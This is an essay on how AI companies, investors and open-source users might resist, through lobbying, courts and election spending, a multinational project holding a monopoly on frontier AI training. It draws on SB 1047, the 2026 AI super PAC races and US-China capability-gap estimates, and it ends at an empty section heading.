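# Political and Legal Resistance by AI Firms and Investors Shut Out of Frontier Development

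## Who would be shut out of frontier AI, and from what

An exclusive AI project is a proposed arrangement for several states to build the most capable AI systems together and forbid everyone else to build them. Supporters expect that a single developer under government control could slow down for safety, which companies racing each other find hard to do. Such a project would also close off a business that some of the world's largest companies are betting on. Those companies, their investors and the programmers who rely on freely downloadable models could fight back in legislatures, courts and election campaigns. How hard they would fight depends first on what the project took from them.

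### Basic terms

A current AI model is an enormous list of numbers called parameters, or weights. To train it, the developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve the output. A frontier model has at or near the highest general capability of its time, and is usually among the most expensive to train. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes a cluster of only a few chips.

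Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so most proposals regulate a proxy, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A compute threshold is a legal limit on that number. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10²¹ FLOP to train and its GPT-4 about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025).

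An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Barnett puts the largest at about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government can stop a developer from training the next one, but it is unlikely to be able to recall copies already downloaded. This is a major reason the designs below target training.

### Three designs for a joint project

The strictest proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose label for AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe a highly secure international facility that would be the only place where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. They suggest two compute thresholds. Above the lower "Frontier Threshold", developers would have to report to their national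 regulator and undergo its audits. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold", training would be illegal by default. Cloud companies, which rent out the computers for most AI training, would have to block oversized runs, and member states would withhold chips from countries that didn't join. Researchers who joined MAGIC would sign non-compete clauses that kept them from taking similar work back to industry.

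The suggested limit for those blocked runs was 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, already on sale when the proposal appeared, had used about twenty times that, so OpenAI could not legally have trained a replacement of the same size under that limit. A follow-up, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), keeps the number and renames the thresholds. Only MAGIC may train systems above a "moratorium threshold". A company may train a system between that and a lower "danger threshold" if it can convince a regulator that the system is safe. Nothing changes below the danger threshold, including for narrow systems used in tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of political feasibility.

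Belfield instead asks what kind of project companies would willingly join. The September 2024 proposal is for a partnership of the US government, allied democracies and Western AI and chip companies, loosely modeled on the F-35 fighter program and its contractors. It would begin as a pilot alongside the private labs. If the pilot went well, later phases would bring in the remaining private and national projects, and Belfield is explicit that this would not happen by "banning" private developers. Chipmakers would instead sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps at some point only to it. Licensed companies could get those chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. A company that stayed out could train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. The design is never formally exclusive, though exclusive chip sales would bring it close to that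 in practice.

The third proposal comes from the research organization Forethought, whose *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares an international project with three alternatives. An international project would constrain any single country's power and look more legitimate than a US-only government project, but it would be more bureaucratic and harder to secure. A United Nations project would be more legitimate still, but less feasible. The most important comparison for excluded firms is with regulated private development. The note lists the international project's greater likelihood of creating a monopoly as an advantage, because a monopoly could reduce racing and allow more time to manage risks, and lists concentrated power and weaker innovation as disadvantages. The author tentatively prefers the international project, but has grown more hesitant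 since first writing the note.

That comparison doesn't by itself require exclusivity, but Forethought goes on to recommend a design that does. Under this design, which borrows from the satellite organization Intelsat, members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same note, allows exceptions. The project could approve outside training above 10²⁷ FLOP, under oversight to verify that the new model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Companies could buy shares in the project but would get no votes.

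Of the three proposals, only MAGIC has a ban without exceptions. Forethought's preferred design has a ban with an exception, and Belfield's partnership has no ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a different sequence, in which an international halt on AI development comes first and a global project is one possible way out of it. Everyone outside the project would remain under the halt's restrictions. Firms would therefore lose access to frontier development before the project existed, and its opening would determine only who regained access.

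How many firms have reason to resist depends on how high the threshold is set. Belfield expects frontier training to become too expensive for any start-up, university or open-source group, leaving only the largest technology companies and the labs partnered with them. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a state-of-the-art model.

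That number would probably not stay small. Better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year in the estimates Barnett collects. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 4×10²⁵ in three years. To keep its monopoly on a given level of ability, a project would have to keep lowering the limit, as Hausenloy and colleagues say MAGIC should. Each cut would restrict smaller companies, and eventually university groups, that had no reason to object at the start.

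### What each form of exclusion takes

A project could keep a company out in four ways, which it could combine. A training ban makes it unlawful for anyone but the project to train above the limit. A reserved license has the same effect by requiring a permit that only the project can hold. The difference matters legally because officials might widen a licensing rule without a new statute, and a firm that is refused a license has a specific decision to contest. Denial of chips requires no rule about training, because governments steer the supply of new chips to the project and everyone else falls behind. Selective absorption brings some labs into the project as contractors or partners and leaves their competitors outside.

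The losses fall differently on each group. The table sets out what would probably follow from each form.

| | Training ban or reserved license | Denial of chips | Absorption of some labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | The next frontier model, and most of the value of research toward it | The same loss, more slowly, with no ban to challenge | Chosen labs keep their work and gain a state customer; the others also risk losing staff to them |
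| Shareholders | The part of the share price that rests on future models | The same part, eroding with each chip generation | A loss for some, possibly a windfall for others |
| Lenders | Repayment from frontier revenue; data centers remain as collateral | Collateral that ages without replacement | Depends on which borrower the project picks and whether it takes on the debts |
| Cloud companies | Their largest training customers, plus a duty to police the rest | The newest chips, their main input | A contract to host the project, or a tenant lost to it |
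| Open-source users | New open-weight models above the limit | Most new large models, since few outsiders could train them | Any release of weights that the absorbed lab would have made on its own |

None of these forms has to stop a company from selling its existing models. The restraint regime that Barnett analyzes would let people keep running existing systems that were not themselves catastrophically dangerous. An excluded firm would therefore keep its current revenue for a while, then lose it as the project's models pulled ahead. It could fund political and legal resistance at first, but would have less money for it each year.

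Shareholders' stake is mostly in expected future profits, which are large and hard to price. Belfield notes that AI prospects account for a significant part of the value of the big US technology companies, that the sector makes up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, and that AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity. Opposition would therefore reach well beyond a few founders, to employees and anyone with a pension in an index fund. Belfield concludes that no US government would want to damage the stock market in that way, and expects companies to oppose a state-run project that excluded them from the frontier. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without paying would meet strong legal and political resistance.

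Cloud companies are harder to classify. They would lose customers under a ban, but a project would need somewhere to train, and few others have the facilities. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis, describes the leading labs as so tied up in cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals that a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly. A training ban would not change who owns the labs, but it would disrupt many of the same contracts.

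Open-source users have the least money at stake per person and no contract to sue on. They could lose access to new frontier models if developers can no longer choose to release the weights themselves. Forethought's draft treaty would require a two-thirds vote of the project's members to release a model's weights.

### No exclusive project exists

As of late 2026, no group of states has set up an exclusive project, and public policy is not close to creating one. In the United States, the leading labs remain in private hands. The Cairo Review reports that the executive order of June 2026 rejected a licensing regime for frontier models and created a voluntary process for labs to give the government access 30 days before release. The joint initiative that the United States and 16 other countries endorsed in October does not shut anyone out. It aims to speed up scientific discovery and widen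 researchers' access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026).

Some political pressure is for restraint without a joint developer. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, and asked for practical measures to follow. Miotti (2026), who co-wrote MAGIC, now argues for prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, which urges governments to act before another warning shot. A prohibition would set the same firms against the government, though they could not complain that a favored competitor was doing what the law forbade them to do.

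Any forecast of how excluded firms would behave must therefore rely on analogy. The nearest cases are recent fights over AI regulation, court doctrine from other industries, and older state or international monopolies that private companies wanted to enter. Each resembles an exclusive AI project in some respects but differs greatly in others.

### When resistance can act

Before a law passes, opponents can try to block, weaken or delay it, as AI companies did with California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. Winning at this stage takes the least effort, because opponents don't have to sue over a bill that fails. The number of chances they get depends on the route the project takes. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine national moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries first, with a treaty built on top, which would let opponents contest the plan separately in each country. Miotti's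 2023 paper mentions a national cap by executive order, which would bypass the legislature and send the dispute straight to court. In the United States, a later president could revoke the order.

Once a rule is in force, a company can ask a judge to suspend it while the case proceeds and then to strike it down. Speed matters because a firm that wins after three years without a new model may have little left to resume. Belfield recommends a partnership with willing companies partly to avoid long lawsuits. Chip allocation would also give companies a less obvious target than a ban, since they would have to challenge purchase contracts or export rules.

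Damages claims come later still. Claimants ask a domestic court or an arbitration tribunal for compensation, which usually leaves the monopoly in place. These claims matter mostly before anyone files them, because a finance ministry that expects a bill in the hundreds of billions may insist on a narrower ban.

Campaigns for repeal or amendment can go on for as long as the project does, and two of the designs would give excluded firms openings at roughly predictable times. Belfield's partnership would decide on a new computing cluster every one to two years, reopening the argument over funding each time. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

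Waiting favors the companies in one respect, because a government that acts late would face opposition from customers as well as lobbyists. Barnett lists AI company influence among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, but classes it as reversible. Society's dependence on AI, with the public support that comes with it, is classed as harder to reverse.

### Why exclusion is a different fight from regulation

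Most of the available evidence about AI companies in politics concerns regulation. A regulated firm files reports, pays for audits, and perhaps delays a release, but it keeps selling its products. Belfield expects complying with frontier rules to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop the model. Such a company can bargain because it would benefit from a higher threshold or a later start date. It may even come to like a rule that weighs more heavily on smaller competitors.

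An excluded firm has much less to bargain over than a regulated one. A later start date would help it, but a reporting exemption or lighter audit would not restore its right to train. To be satisfied, it would need an exception, a place inside the project, or payment. Miotti's proposal creates both situations by setting two thresholds. A lab working between them would have to persuade a regulator, but going above the upper one would require overturning a law.

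A single firm would probably resist exclusion in much the same way as regulation, but more strongly. It is less clear that the industry as a whole would, because regulation tends to burden all the leading developers at once, while a project that hires some of them divides them. A lab with the contract to build the project's models would have good reason to defend the monopoly against its former allies.

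## Lobbying and election spending against AI rules

The closest American precedent for a fight over frontier training is California's SB 1047, a bill that the state legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Most of the industry fought the bill even though it would have let companies train models of any size. Many of the same companies and investors have since gone from writing letters to financing election campaigns, with much less success.

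### What SB 1047 asked of developers

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The 10²⁶ threshold is a hundred times MAGIC's proposed limit on private training.

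Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol, then publish a redacted copy and follow the protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm would have been illegal. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

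The attorney general could have sued violators. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first offense ($10 million if that computation cost $100 million) and 30% for later offenses. A court could also have ordered a developer to stop. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

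### The campaign against the bill

More than 150 organizations and people opposed SB 1047, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one in a Senate tally reported in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The opponents included AI companies, trade groups, venture capital firms, members of Congress and San Francisco's mayor. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would deter innovation, and Google told them that it would make California one of the worst places in the world to develop AI. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with the start-up incubator Y Combinator warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI holdings, ran the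 most public and combative part of the campaign, and one of its partners predicted that other states would copy the bill.

Almost no start-up trains a $100 million model, so the founders' objection depended on an indirect effect. Many start-ups build their products on open-weight models that larger companies give away. Meta, the largest American company releasing such models, argued that developers would stop releasing them if the law held developers responsible for what strangers did with the copies. Start-ups would then lose access to new free models, and one Berkeley professor predicted that foreign models, probably Chinese ones, would take the lead within a year.

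The final text supports part of this argument. The duty to take reasonable care against critical harms extended to certain modified copies, including ones other people had made. A company that released its weights would therefore have had to guard against changes it could not see or reverse. But the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so the widely repeated claim that a "kill switch" would end open-source AI was wrong.

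Wiener made several concessions. An earlier version of the bill made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing, which led Y Combinator to warn in its letter that developers could go to jail. The final version relied on civil suits instead. The AI company Anthropic offered to support the bill if it received several amendments, including the removal of a proposed state Frontier Model Division. The final text has no such division. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owned a competing lab, endorsed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two of the most cited researchers in AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

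None of this stopped the bill in the legislature. The state Senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. After a summer of lobbying, the Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. The campaign may have helped turn a few senators against the bill.

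Both sides also commissioned polls. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, one poll by opponents used such loaded wording that it caused a small scandal. Supporters responded with a poll using wording that people from both sides had agreed on. In that poll, Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25%.

Lobbying seems to have worked better against bills that drew less attention in the same session. One would have fined social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children. Amendments close to Meta's recommendations lowered the fines and made the law harder to trigger before the bill left the Senate Appropriations Committee, and its author withdrew it. He told Pluribus News that the industry had deliberately targeted that committee. Another author withdrew a bill against AI discrimination after the Senate cut it back.

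### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computation and ignored how people would use them. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only law might be justified.

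Supporters of SB 1047 didn't believe Newsom's explanation for his veto. As Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody had opposed the bill for sparing small models, and the industry had demanded that exemption. The blog attributes the veto to a few wealthy donors, above all the investor Ron Conway. Conway gave $200,000 to help Newsom fight the 2021 recall election and organized other technology executives behind him. He reportedly also lobbied against SB 1047. The blog says something similar is probably true of the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan.

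Concern for California's economy could also explain the veto, without any favors. At an AI symposium in May, Newsom had warned that overregulation could put California "in a perilous position". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto, arguing that Newsom saw the technology industry as the crown jewel of the state's economy. Connecticut's governor had stopped an AI bill that year by threatening a veto, and Colorado's had signed one reluctantly. Governors answer for jobs and tax revenue statewide, so they may give companies' threats to leave more weight than legislators do.

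Most likely, Newsom was already leaning toward a veto and industry pressure pushed him further. The number of opponents can't explain the veto, because the same opponents had just lost badly in both chambers. Access to Newsom may have mattered, but the public evidence for it is circumstantial and comes from the bill's supporters. The distinction may not matter much to a company trying to stop an exclusive project, since it needs only one official or small group with the power to block the project. A project founded on a US treaty would be a fairly easy target, because ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate and 34 senators could prevent it.

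### What became law afterward

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener also wrote this bill, drawing on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, but it mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It drops SB 1047's outside audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first offense involving a $100 million model.

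New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that removed the ban, brought the text close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

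Resistance in both states delayed and weakened regulation but did not prevent it. The companies could accept the remaining requirements because several of them already published safety frameworks. An exclusive project would leave less room for such a compromise.

### Attempts to override the states

After failing to keep states from regulating AI, much of the industry asked Congress to preempt state laws, since valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass it, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed that bill without it.

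President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. The White House also pressured individual legislators. It pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Fiefia campaigned against AI money and won his race for the state Senate.

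In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would override state AI laws for three years, a much shorter period than the first moratorium. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the executive order and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The states' laws still stood in early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects them to survive the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

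A federal law creating an exclusive project would also preempt state law. Companies that have spent two years arguing for a single national rule would then have reason to defend state authority, and might start by supporting states such as Montana that have passed right-to-compute laws.

### How the election committees work

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In practice it buys its own advertisements for or against a candidate, and it must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Many super PACs work alongside a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Tax rules bar these nonprofits from making election campaigns their primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that campaigns must account for less than half of their spending.

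The AI committees copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent heavily against a few candidates who favored regulation, and supported friendly candidates in both parties (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Its advertisements had to make legislators afraid of becoming the next target, but they didn't have to persuade voters about cryptocurrency. Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024.

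The super PAC network Leading the Future started in August 2025 and supports light regulation under one national law. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million. That month its disclosed donations were only about $50 million, so the announced total may have included pledges or money for affiliated nonprofits.

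The opposing network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Newspapers took Anthropic's February gift to be campaign money, but the company had barred its use in elections. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic disclosed this restriction only after reporters asked whether the gift complied with the rules for government contractors, and concluded that Public First might be less powerful than it appeared. Other donors evidently provided campaign money instead, because by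 late June pro-safety committees had spent nearly $28 million, against $22 million by Leading the Future and its allies.

Meta set up its own committees in August and September 2025, one for California and another for state races elsewhere, and promised them tens of millions of dollars. The most widely quoted total for AI spending in the 2026 elections, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, excludes state races.

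### The Bores primary

More than a quarter of that money went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running for an open seat in Congress. Leading the Future made him its main target and spent about $8.1 million against him. Stan puts Public First's spending in support of him at about $15 million, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from all the pro-safety committees.

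Bores lost on June 23, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. The result was hardly a victory for Leading the Future, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. He promised on election night to take his cues from neither AI company, and the network didn't publicly celebrate Bores's defeat.

It is hard to tell how the AI money affected the race. Nathan Calvin, of the AI safety group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Public First was spending about twice as much to promote Bores, which could also explain his rise. Lasher was the favorite throughout and had $10 million in support from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. Without any AI money, Lasher would probably still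 have won, and Bores would be less well known.

### The November 2026 results

After New York, the AI committees largely withdrew from close races. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its only large spending on a close race was in South Carolina, where its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the US Senate. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

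In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) reviewed the competitive races decided by the morning after the election. AI groups had spent on nine of them, in some cases only during the primary. One of the groups, Alliance for a Better Future, is a conservative organization that belongs to neither of the large networks.

| Race | AI money, by group | Outcome for that side |
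| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), Leading the Future | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), Leading the Future | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), Public First | Won |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), Public First | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), Public First | Won |
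| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), mainly Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |

The AI groups' side lost seven of the nine races, but that doesn't show AI money drove voters away. In eight of the nine, the groups supported a Republican, and Democrats won control of Congress that night, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Most of those Republicans might have lost even without the AI money. Some of the sums were also too small to have decided a statewide race.

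The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought of the industry, because people were voting directly on part of its business. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state measures. People who oppose a nearby data center may not support a government monopoly on frontier AI, but the results suggest that companies fighting such a monopoly couldn't count on much public sympathy.

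### What the money bought

After the 2026 elections, the super PAC Fairshake reported that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. It could have lost every competitive race and still reported a win rate of about 80%. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

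The crypto industry spent more than $64 million in Ohio to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, more than it had ever spent on one race, but he won. White argues that legislators now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. That is a problem for AI companies that copied its method, which works only while legislators believe the threat.

Small donations to candidates who are certain to reach Congress may still buy goodwill, or at least a returned phone call. The effect of the spending on legislators who were never targeted is harder to measure. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that much of the spending is a signal, and that Leading the Future's message is that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Spending reports wouldn't show whether a legislator decided not to sponsor an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores. But the visible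 cases are evidence against such a deterrent effect. Lasher and Fiefia both ran as supporters of AI regulation and won. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Some of the committees' advertisements avoided the subject of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that Leading the Future's Republican arm aired for a congressional candidate in Texas. It called him a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to artificial intelligence was a line about investing in technology to compete with China. He won the nomination. Campaigning on other issues makes sense for AI companies while AI is unpopular but matters little to most voters. In one survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, and another poll found that 57% of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

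An exclusive project would probably take away that advantage, because a plan to shut some of the country's largest companies out of their main line of research would be front-page news for months. The companies would have far more reason to spend, and could easily afford ten times the $79 million that AI committees spent in 2026. But Ohio suggests that more money won't reliably defeat even one well-known senator. Excluded firms would probably do better to concentrate quietly on legislators and officials whose votes could block the project.

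### Would exclusion unite the industry?

AI companies have not yet united for or against a major rule. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic eventually came to favor it. The companies were in much the same business and the bill would have treated them alike, so the disagreement must have come partly from how they saw the risks or what they expected to gain politically. The election networks later divided the same way. Kovacevich even argues that nobody would have created Leading the Future if Anthropic hadn't been promoting state laws.

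Anthropic is still far from supporting a monopoly. In the July statement announcing its second donation, Anthropic (2026) called for independent testing, civil penalties and, eventually, a way for governments to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These proposals assume that private companies will go on building frontier models. A ban like MAGIC's would stop both Anthropic and OpenAI from doing so, and would give the two networks a common cause for the first time. Some of Public First's other donors might not follow Anthropic if they care more about safety than about any company's future.

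Absorbing one or two labs into the project would divide the industry again and could affect who is allowed to spend on elections. Federal law bars government contractors from making contributions in federal elections, so a lab that worked for the project under a US government contract could not give to a super PAC, although its executives could still give their own money. The firms left outside would not face this restriction unless they held federal contracts for other work, as several of the largest do.

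## The argument that restricting domestic developers hands the lead to China

Whichever companies were left out of an exclusive project, most would probably argue publicly that stopping American developers would give China the lead. The argument depends on three claims: that China will keep developing frontier AI whatever the United States does, that the restriction will slow American developers more than Chinese ones, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the restriction averts.

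The strength of the argument also depends on how much a rule slows developers down. A country with a six-month lead can spend six weeks on safety tests and still be ahead, so the argument was fairly weak against SB 1047, which would have let companies train models of any size. It is much stronger against a ban, because banned firms stop altogether and the country stays ahead only if the project replaces them in time.

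### How the industry uses it

In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) responded to the Trump administration's request for AI Action Plan proposals with a letter signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. Lehane wrote that state AI laws gave China an advantage through "regulatory arbitrage", since states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. He asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier model security and gave SB 1047 as his example, although Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier. He made a similar argument about copyright, writing that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones lost the protection of fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

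Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent years asking for AI regulation. TechTarget reported that Google asked the White House to preempt what it called "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules". Investors had made the argument about China earlier and more bluntly. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen ranked Chinese dominance of AI above every other risk from the technology and urged America to build as fast as it could.

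Anthropic shares the fear of a Chinese lead but draws a different conclusion from it. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic writes that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", and argues for tighter limits on China's access to computing power rather than for leaving American companies alone.

Fox News reported that Leading the Future's targets in the 2026 elections included candidates who wanted more guardrails on AI, which critics said could "cede growth to China". The argument took up one line of the group's Texas advertisement.

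Voters probably don't accept looser rules as the price of staying ahead of China. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Respondents were choosing between rules and speed in general, and they might answer differently if asked about losing to China. Voters may also feel differently about a ban than about safety rules.

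### How large is the American lead?

Researchers usually measure the gap in time, by asking how long ago an American model reached the score that a Chinese model has now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a public index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, a research group, has its own index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), runs tests that include unpublished questions. Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability alone in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

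| Source | Chinese models | Lag behind the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | The best at each point since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months on hacking |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

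Raschka's figure is the most recent and the smallest. It was 64 days when the Chinese lab Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It compares only publicly available models, so it doesn't cover what either country's labs have in private.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, but eight months behind on CAISI's broader set. *How far behind are open models?* finds a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, which can also leak into its training data. Raschka's three-month estimate may be too low for the same reason.

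Some analysts think the United States has already lost its lead. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China "has caught up", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. But a small difference in score can take months to close. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

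The United States seems to lead China by about three to eight months. If every American lab stopped tomorrow and Chinese labs kept their current pace, China would catch up within that time. Excluded firms would be right to call that a short lead. Their assumption that Chinese labs could keep their pace is weaker.

### What Chinese labs get from America

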